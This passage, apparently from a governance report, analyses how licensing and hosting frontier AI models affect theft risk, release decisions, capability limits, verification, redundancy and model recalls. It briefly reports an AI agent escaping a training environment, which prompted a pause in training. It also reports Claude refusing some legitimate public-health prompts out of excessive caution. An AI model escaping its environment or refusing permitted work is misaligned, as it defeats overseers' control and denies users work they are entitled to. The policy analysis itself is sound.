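| 2.8× (halving every 8 months) | 1.3× | 1.7× | 4.0× |
| 10× (newer best guess) | 1.8× | 3.2× | 22× |
| 50× (high end of the newer range) | 2.7× | 7.1× | 184× |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even faster rate by tracking the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of ability. This may overstate how much methods contribute. If the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed, as many people believe Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 did, the next one will seem like a large improvement even if it uses no new methods.

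The figures in the table are mostly upper limits, because they assume that the partner would have learned nothing without the licence, even though much progress is public. If only one of the two halvings over those 16 months came from secret methods, the licence would give the partner a twofold improvement instead of a fourfold one. The partner would gain even less if much of the improvement came from better data and it received only the methods.

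The calculation also counts only the final training run, so it leaves out what a partner could save on the expensive experiments that developers first run to find out what works. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served other purposes too, but the gap suggests that a tested recipe could save a partner much more than the calculation shows.

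A very rich partner, though, could buy four times the compute. RAND estimates that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year, so a factor of four is about ten months of growth.

### Whether licensed know-how has improved a partner's models

The public evidence is thin. The FTC's documents show that partners had access and hoped to learn from it, but the documents only run to September 2024 and don't measure any effect on a partner's models.

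Apple provides the best evidence for distillation. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) reports that Apple attributed a "huge upgrade" in its AI features to its collaboration with Google. Since Apple also says that most of the new models learned from Gemini's outputs, distillation very probably helped. Nobody outside the companies can say how much, because Apple changed other things at the same time, including the design of one of the models that run on its devices. This is evidence about outputs, and little can be inferred from it about research methods.

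Microsoft is the more important test because it had the broadest known rights to a developer's methods. It announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and released its first reasoning model the following June. "We got here in six months," Suleyman told Semafor, and he said Microsoft now matched the state of the art of a few months earlier. OpenAI's methods may have given Microsoft a head start, but a company with a great deal of money, experienced staff hired from elsewhere and access to published research could be expected to move this fast without one.

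Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, wrote that Microsoft built every component itself, from the architecture to post-training, and avoided distillation. This is evidence against Microsoft having copied OpenAI's code or trained on its outputs, but Microsoft's engineers could still have known which approaches had worked at OpenAI and written their own versions. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to stress its independence, since the same announcement promised "long term self-sufficiency".

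Licensed know-how probably helped Microsoft somewhat, but there is no good public evidence that it helped a lot. By late 2026 Microsoft had not clearly built a frontier model, despite years of access to OpenAI's methods, while Meta had built one without any publicly known licence to another developer's methods. This suggests that licensed know-how is not decisive, but the comparison isn't fair, because a contract restricted Microsoft's own work on large models until about the start of 2026.

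### Methods that spread anyway

Many methods reach competitors without a licence. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the core of RLHF. Frontier developers now publish less about how they train their best models, but their employees change jobs and other researchers often find the same ideas. DeepSeek appeared to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years.

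If competitors would discover a method within three months anyway, licensing it gives the partner a 1.3-fold gain at RAND's rate or a 1.8-fold gain at Epoch's newer rate. A 16-month lead is probably unusual for a single idea, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only about half a year. But a licence can renew a short lead with each new method for as long as it runs. The partner can also learn which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish.

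Spreading some kinds of know-how is good. If Microsoft is going to build powerful models whatever OpenAI does, it is better that Microsoft knows how to make them follow instructions, resist misuse and reveal signs of dangerous behaviour. RAND takes no position on whether the spread of general insights is good or bad for society, a question it calls highly contested.

This is a strong argument for sharing safety methods but a weaker one for broad research licences, because a developer can publish a safety method, or give it to a partner, without granting a broad licence. But some safety methods also make models more capable. RLHF made models better at following people's wishes, and also far more useful and so more profitable to build. Post-training methods like it are also cheap to apply, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out, along with inference methods, as ways for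 small teams to strengthen models they had downloaded. If those methods leaked from a partner, they could help people who could not use a recipe that needs a billion dollars' worth of chips.

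## Release decisions, agreements and verification when there are more deployers

A company that lawfully holds a frontier model could do as much damage as someone who stole it if the company released the model before anyone understood the dangers. Sharing weights and know-how may increase the number of companies that could make that mistake, that would have to keep an agreement to hold back, and that inspectors would have to watch.

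### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several laboratories each discover how to make a flu virus more contagious, and each must decide whether to publish. All of them want what is best for the world. Most conclude that publishing would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and publishes, so the others' caution makes no difference. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone on its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the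 item was worth less.

For AI, the decision may be about one model that several companies hold, or a dangerous ability that several companies' models have reached. Suppose each company has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous release is safe. If *n* companies decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^*n*, the same formula used earlier for thefts. The chance is 14.3 per cent for three companies, 18.5 per cent for the four that can clearly release a frontier model without another firm's consent (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and 26.5 per cent for six.

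Companies that rely on the same tests will often make the same mistakes, and as with theft, shared causes lower the combined risk. If about half of each company's 5 per cent risk comes from a shared error, the combined risk falls to 9.8 per cent for three companies and 16.6 per cent for six.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. Companies could follow it by voting. If release required a majority of three independent companies, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 14.3 to 0.7 per cent. Companies could also follow it without meeting, by each setting a higher threshold for release. Suppose their estimates of a model's net benefit follow a bell curve around the true value. To bring the combined risk for three companies back to 5 per cent, each should release only if its estimate exceeds zero by about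 half a standard deviation. With six companies, the threshold rises to about three-quarters of a standard deviation. To set this threshold, a company needs to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a secret licence would lead it to underestimate that number.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without society's consent have often done a lot of good. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. The same arithmetic that makes bad releases more likely also makes it harder for a group to suppress a good one. The objection is weaker when a mistake is permanent. A company can't take back a dangerous model's weights once it has published them, but it can still change a model it runs itself.

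The original argument also assumes that everyone is altruistic. AI companies earn money from releases, so each is probably more likely to release too early than it would be through honest misjudgement alone.

### When a licensee adds to the risk

The formula counts companies that can act alone, so a licensee adds to the risk of a wrong release only if it can act without the developer's consent. In the table, one developer and one licensee each independently have a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a model, whether it is dangerous or good.

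| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a good model stays unreleased |
|---|---|---|
| Either company may release alone | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| The licensee needs the developer's consent, but not the reverse | 5% | 5% |
| Every release needs both companies | 0.25% | 9.75% |

If only the licensee needs consent, it can release only what the developer would have released anyway, so the risk is the same as with no licence. If every release needs both companies' consent, a dangerous release is much less likely than if the developer decided alone, but good models are also held back more often.

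On the public terms, Amazon needs Anthropic's consent to release a new Claude model, while Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's unreleased models are unclear.

The table covers only whether a model is released. A licensee can also put a developer-approved model into a product with weaker filters, longer conversations or more access to other software. To prevent this, consent has to cover the product as well as the model.

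### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In the best-known case of a licensee releasing a model before its developer, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, to leave his wife. Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting conversations to five exchanges. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, five weeks after the Bing launch, and Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on it all along. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that people at OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the integration.

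An earlier test in India is more troubling because it bypassed the joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 Roose reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved OpenAI's models, but later acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

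The companies seem to have agreed that a release needed approval from both, but Microsoft then acted as if it could decide alone. It could do so because it had a working copy and no technical barrier forced it to wait for the board.

This case only partly fits the unilateralist's curse, which describes altruists who disagree about whether an action is beneficial. Microsoft also wanted to take search customers from Google. OpenAI did not resist very hard. By Kokotajlo's account, its board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the Indian test. The harm was small, and Microsoft reduced it within ten days because it was running the model itself. The companies have since rewritten their agreement twice. The case is still relevant because a consent rule failed at one of the few partnerships publicly known to have had one.

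### The limits on capability that OpenAI proposed

If companies can't be relied on to hold back individually, they could agree to do so together. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, OpenAI suggested a way to measure such a slowdown.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each word in a test document, the model gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the words, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would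 be a perplexity that developers promise not to go below. The comparison works only if all developers use the same test text.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made this part of a proposal for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

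OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin also notes that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismissed the proposal as an elaborate way of having no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but without those three details nobody can tell whether a company is complying.

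Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but had reservations about basing a limit on loss. Loss measures a model after pre-training and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave well. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

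In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

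A partner that only fine-tunes a licensed model does not change the base model's perplexity, so it could keep making the model more capable for years without approaching the limit.

### Whether a licensee or host would be bound

As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually. Its promise would cover the models it trains itself. Running someone else's model involves no training, so the promise would not cover a host in that role.

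An agreement to limit training would partly constrain even partners that hadn't signed it. If OpenAI declined to train a model beyond the limit, Microsoft couldn't license that model. But Microsoft also trains its own models, and it had rights to OpenAI's research methods at least until April 2026. Unless Microsoft also signed, it could use what it had learned to train models beyond the limit OpenAI was observing.

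The closest thing to an existing agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both host frontier models.

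A single developer's voluntary promises are even less likely to cover its partners. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it was delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The 14-day wait applies to Anthropic's own research and is meant to slow a loop in which AI models build better AI models. A partner that had the new model during those 14 days could use it to develop its own next model, unless its contract prevented this.

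A developer can close this gap by writing its own promises into its contracts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a named officer responsible for checking that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. This is sensible, but the contracts are private, so outsiders can't see which promises Anthropic has passed on to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

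A law would be more reliable because it could cover every company that runs a frontier model, whoever trained it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests legislation based on risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports a proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. Nobody has yet drafted the definition that would determine whether the law binds hosts and licensees. If the law covered only "developers", the loopholes above would remain.

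### Commitments that depend on competitors

Some of Anthropic's promises apply only if other companies behave in a certain way. Until February 2026, its policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic then dropped this promise, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote to the old promise already allowed an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards. They at first disliked the change but came to see it as more honest than keeping a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

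An appendix to the current policy sets out three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
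| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

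The two promises to delay are less likely to apply when there are more frontier developers. The first requires a clear lead, which is harder to establish over six competitors than over three. The second requires every competitor to give strong evidence that its models are safe. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, all of them will succeed 51 per cent of the time when there are three and 26 per cent of the time when there are six. The promise to copy better safeguards, which doesn't require delay, becomes more likely to apply, because one good example is enough and more competitors will produce more examples.

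Hosts do not count here, because the wording concerns competitors that *develop* such models. A licence matters if it changes whether the partner becomes a developer. If Microsoft used OpenAI's methods to build a highly capable model, Anthropic might lose the clear lead that would have obliged it to wait. One developer's contract can therefore loosen another's safety commitments. A licence that led a partner not to build its own model would have the opposite effect.

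OpenAI's safety framework has a simpler version of the same idea. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). One such release is enough. If each of three competitors has a 5 per cent chance of making one, the chance that OpenAI becomes free to lower its standards is again 14.3 per cent, and with six competitors it is 26.5 per cent. The most optimistic company would then influence the other companies' decisions as well as its own.

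### More parties to an agreement

The number of pairs of companies grows much faster than the number of companies, because *n* companies form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In late 2026 there are four clear frontier developers, which form 6 pairs. If Microsoft, Moonshot and xAI also count, there are seven developers and 21 pairs.

The number of pairs matters if each company has to check for itself that every other company is keeping its word. A trusted inspector that deals with each company separately needs only one relationship per company, four or seven in total, which is one reason Anthropic's policy favours third-party oversight of all frontier developers. Getting every company to join is still a problem, even with an inspector. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 66 per cent with four companies and 48 per cent with seven.

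Which companies join an agreement can matter more than how many do. Adding xAI to an agreement among American companies would add one more party under the same government, while adding Moonshot would mean bringing in China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Amodei puts less weight on such a deal and thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right, the number of American licensees is a fairly minor obstacle to a useful agreement. That number matters much more if American companies could get most of the benefit by slowing down for a few months. Models of AI races address the separate question of how the number of competitors affects their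 willingness to take risks.

### What inspectors would check

Companies and governments will not hold back for long if they have only each other's promises to rely on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower protection programmes. The layers overlap so that a cheat who defeats one is still likely to face another. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

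Monitoring devices need not reveal everything a company does. In one common scheme, the operator keeps sealed records of its computations, and inspectors pick a few at random and rerun them on trusted machines to see if the results match. Suppose 1 per cent of the work at a site breaks the rules. The chance that *k* random checks catch some of it is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which reaches 95 per cent at about 300 checks. That number is the same whatever the size of the site, but inspectors need that many checks at each site. If there are 20 similar sites and the cheating could be at any one of them, they need about 6,000 checks for the same assurance.

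In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would rule out new frontier models. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to declared sites, where inspectors could count the chips and check their use. The treaty would also prohibit research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify.

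Neither document sorts the work by its dependence on sharing. The table is an attempt to do so.

| Task | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Finding and counting chips | Chips and sites, whoever owns them |
| Checking what the chips computed | Sites, and differences between operators' systems |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Distinct versions of models |
| Checking that running models match the tested versions | Copies and hosts |
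| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Organisations |
| Enforcing limits on research | People who know the methods |

Hosting adds little to the most expensive verification tasks, such as counting chips, because inspectors would have to count Amazon's chips whether or not Amazon ran Claude on them. Extra copies of a model need not add much work either. Identical copies have the same cryptographic fingerprint, so inspectors could test the model once and then compare fingerprints at every host.

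Adapting a model makes more work for inspectors, because even slight fine-tuning changes its fingerprint. If a licensee makes 50 versions of a model, inspectors have to test them all or decide which changes are too small to matter. Research licences are even harder to verify, because inspectors cannot fingerprint what an engineer knows, and each company that learns the methods is another place where forbidden research could happen.

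### Hosts as witnesses

However, a host can be an independent witness to what a developer does. A developer that owned all its data centres could start a training run that only its staff knew about. If it rented them from Amazon, Amazon would also know roughly how many chips it was using, for how long and how much electricity they used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, verify what their customers report, and in some cases enforce the rules by cutting off access.

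For example, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips under a steady load for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with the time of day. The companies that rent chips to Anthropic could probably confirm the delay from this difference, without reading any of its data. A developer that used several hosts would need to mislead all of them.

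Reinforcement learning makes this kind of evidence less clear, because much of it consists of running the model on practice problems, which can look a lot like serving customers. A limit on perplexity would also push developers to put more resources into reinforcement learning. A host could still report how much computing was used in total, but might not know what it was for.

The more serious problem is that the host may not report what it knows. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These hosts would lose money if a regulator stopped their partner, and their contracts presumably require them to keep its secrets. A host with those interests is a useful source only if the law requires it to report and punishes it for lying. Google and Meta have large data centres of their own, so for much of their work there is no outside host to ask.

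Hosts would therefore be most useful alongside evaluators who work inside the developer. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can learn what a training run is for, and the host can confirm that there isn't another run elsewhere.

### Government control of access

OpenAI argued in 2023 that decisions about deploying the most powerful AI systems needed "strong public oversight", and had in mind an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Oversight in the United States seems to have developed much less formally. PPC Land reports that Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was going further and deciding which organisations could use new models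 from Anthropic and OpenAI.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the CNBC report. Anthropic had itself chosen who could use its Mythos model for cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. The government now reportedly had to approve both lists of partners. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the White House described participation as voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. But the report is weak evidence for a settled system of control, and two months later Trump was telling AI companies to police themselves.

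A government veto over releases can reduce the risk from the unilateralist's curse. If four companies each have a 5 per cent chance of making a wrong release, the chance that at least one does so is 18.5 per cent. An independent reviewer that wrongly approved only 5 per cent of dangerous releases would cut this to 0.9 per cent. Licensees would also add less risk, because one acting without the developer's consent would still need the government's approval.

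A real government might judge a model by its usefulness to the armed forces or by who would profit from it, and a single authority that wrongly refused approval could keep a valuable defensive tool from everyone. A government that approves a developer's list of partners can only shorten it, while one that chose the partners itself could give a model to an organisation that the developer would have refused. The reported arrangement covered access to particular models, which mostly means sending requests to them. As far as anyone has reported, it did not determine which companies may hold the weights.

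American approval also stops at the border. No list of partners in Washington affects who can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

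## What a second deployer protects against, and what it makes harder

A second company with the same model can also provide redundancy, which has three benefits. A host can keep the service running when another operator's machines fail. A licensee with enough know-how could take over maintaining a model if its developer collapsed or could no longer supply it. A second team of testers might find faults that the developer had missed. The main drawback is that if a model turns out to be dangerous, every company running it has to withdraw it.

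### Keeping the service running

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic's own Claude service had an outage. Programs that relied on it received error messages, and Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, lists slower software development among the effects. Claude on Amazon Bedrock kept working. Neural Inverse's status notice, *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026), told customers that the company had moved all of its coding tool's traffic to Bedrock and that they should notice no disruption.

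That was one company, but if most of Anthropic's customers had moved in the same hour, Bedrock would have needed enough idle chips to serve them all, and chips are scarce.

If two hosts are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both are down at the same time only 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But both hosts run the same weights, so a fault in the model affects both. If such faults disable the model 0.5 per cent of the time, customers lose access to it at least 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and adding more hosts does not reduce that minimum.

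Outages like the one in June are only a nuisance, but they would matter more if hospitals or network defenders came to depend on a single model.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and for a few days it was unclear whether the company would survive. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft was rumoured to be ready to hire them all to work under Altman and Greg Brockman, according to Windows Central. Jones (2023) reported in Fortune that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, complained that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in how OpenAI was run. The board soon reinstated Altman.

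Nadella claimed that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to carry on. On the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023), he said that Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", and "not just to serve the product".

Whether a company can develop a model further or only serve it matters for safety. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, a company that can only serve the model can add filters or switch it off, but may not know how to retrain it. A company that can develop it further can repair the model and eventually replace it.

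Microsoft had the rights and the chips to do this, but probably not the staff. The people who had trained GPT-4 worked at OpenAI, and the rumoured plan depended on hiring them. If they had gone to several different companies instead, Microsoft would have had the weights and code but few people who had built a frontier model. Microsoft seems to have concluded that it relied too heavily on OpenAI. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, links Microsoft's later deal with Inflection to a rethink after the crisis.

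Rights like Microsoft's also apply when the developer stops on purpose. If a board halts work on a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, a partner with the weights, the methods and a standing offer to the staff could carry on without the board. The licence that protects the public from a developer's collapse therefore also makes it harder for the developer's board to stop work on a model.

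### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense chose to give up its main supplier of frontier AI. It had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of Defense, had six months to stop.

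The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the next week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The military took much longer. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer said it would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Scientific American explained that staff had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system. About 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all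 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon missed an end-of-August target but had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), which cites a BBC story.

So the change took about seven months. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said it had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs the Maven system, which used Claude, so Sankar had an interest in saying this. It may still be true, because the military could keep using Claude while it installed the alternatives. Anthropic had offered to help with the move and to keep its models available "for as long as required". Because the replacement was orderly, it provides little evidence about the effects of a sudden loss.

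The order applied to Claude wherever it ran, so more hosts for Claude would not have helped. The Pentagon needed other models and turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer can fall behind.

The court records also suggest that if Anthropic had suddenly gone out of business, the Pentagon would probably have been able to keep running the Claude it had, but not to replace it with a newer model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the model does not change on its own. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, which the Pentagon could not have done. In a related case, the federal appeals court in Washington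 said the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

### A second team to look for faults

Partners test the models they receive. Before a new Claude model goes into use at the Pentagon, the cloud companies and the Pentagon each run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work.

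There seems to be no public case of a partner's tests finding a dangerous fault that the developer had missed. The closest example in the court's order is from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The fault was excessive caution, and the customer found it while using the model.

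The lack of public reports is weak evidence that partners find nothing, because a partner that found a serious fault would normally tell the developer in private, and neither would gain much from announcing it.

How much a second team adds depends on how much its tests differ from the developer's. Suppose the developer's tests miss 10 per cent of serious faults. If the partner's tests catch half of those faults, 5 per cent get through, but if they mostly repeat the developer's tests and catch only a tenth of those faults, 9 per cent do. Outside evaluators can provide the same benefit without becoming deployers, as long as the developer gives them enough access. A partner's main advantage is that it sees its customers use the model for work that an evaluator may never think to imitate.

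### Withdrawing a model from every host

If each host has a 95 per cent chance of completing a recall in time, and their failures are independent, the chance that every host does so is 85.7 per cent with three hosts and 73.5 per cent with six. The table compares this lower chance of a full recall with the gain in reliability, using the earlier example in which each host is down 1 per cent of the time and half of that downtime comes from a shared fault.

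| Hosts | All down at the same time | At least one late with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 0.50% | 26.5% |

The second host provides nearly all of the gain, while every further host makes a late recall more likely. The risks in the last column are probably somewhat too high, because hosts that receive the same clear instruction and follow the same procedure will tend to succeed or fail together. This brings the risk closer to 5 per cent.

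When one host is slow to withdraw a dangerous model, the harm depends on the kind of danger. If criminals are using the model to attack computer networks, they can move to whichever host still offers it. If the model gives bad medical advice, the delay endangers only that host's customers.

Anthropic has already withdrawn models through a host. On 12 June 2026, Amazon announced that it was cutting off all customers worldwide from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic's request, because of a US export-control directive. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a page from an outage-tracking service, reproduces the notice. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) times it at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, which was still the evening of 12 June in Virginia.

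This is encouraging, but it was an easy case because the government's directive left Amazon little reason to argue. A harder case would be a developer wanting to withdraw a profitable model because of disputed evidence that it was dangerous. Revoking customers' access is also simpler than deleting every copy of the weights, and the notice does not mention deletion.

The contracts are private, so it is unclear whether a developer can force an unwilling partner to withdraw a model. Anthropic's published retirement dates don't cover the services that partners operate. Anthropic also checks major contracts internally against its safety policy, but this is much weaker than a public right of recall. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, so OpenAI could probably recall a model from Microsoft only if the contract makes an exception.

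Recalls are harder still when partners have adapted or distilled the model. A licensee has to find every version it has fine-tuned and decide which ones share the fault. If Google withdrew a Gemini model, the Apple models trained on its outputs would keep working, possibly with some of its faults.

### Customers who don't want a recall to be possible

Anthropic had no technical means of recalling the Claude models the Pentagon had deployed. In April it told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for them and could not see how the Pentagon used them (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). If Anthropic had discovered that a Claude Gov model was dangerous, it could have warned the Pentagon and asked it to stop using the model. Anthropic would also have been less likely to discover the danger, because the monitoring on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk but Anthropic does not see the scores.

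The Pentagon wanted a model that nobody else could switch off. It called Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working". On 25 September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised national-security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Bot Mutiny recounts that the majority also held that the law does not require a bad motive.

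On that reading, the Pentagon might have grounds to exclude a developer that kept the power to recall a model from military systems, even if only for safety. The California court had found a parallel designation unlawful in August, under a different statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

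### Which dangers redundancy reduces

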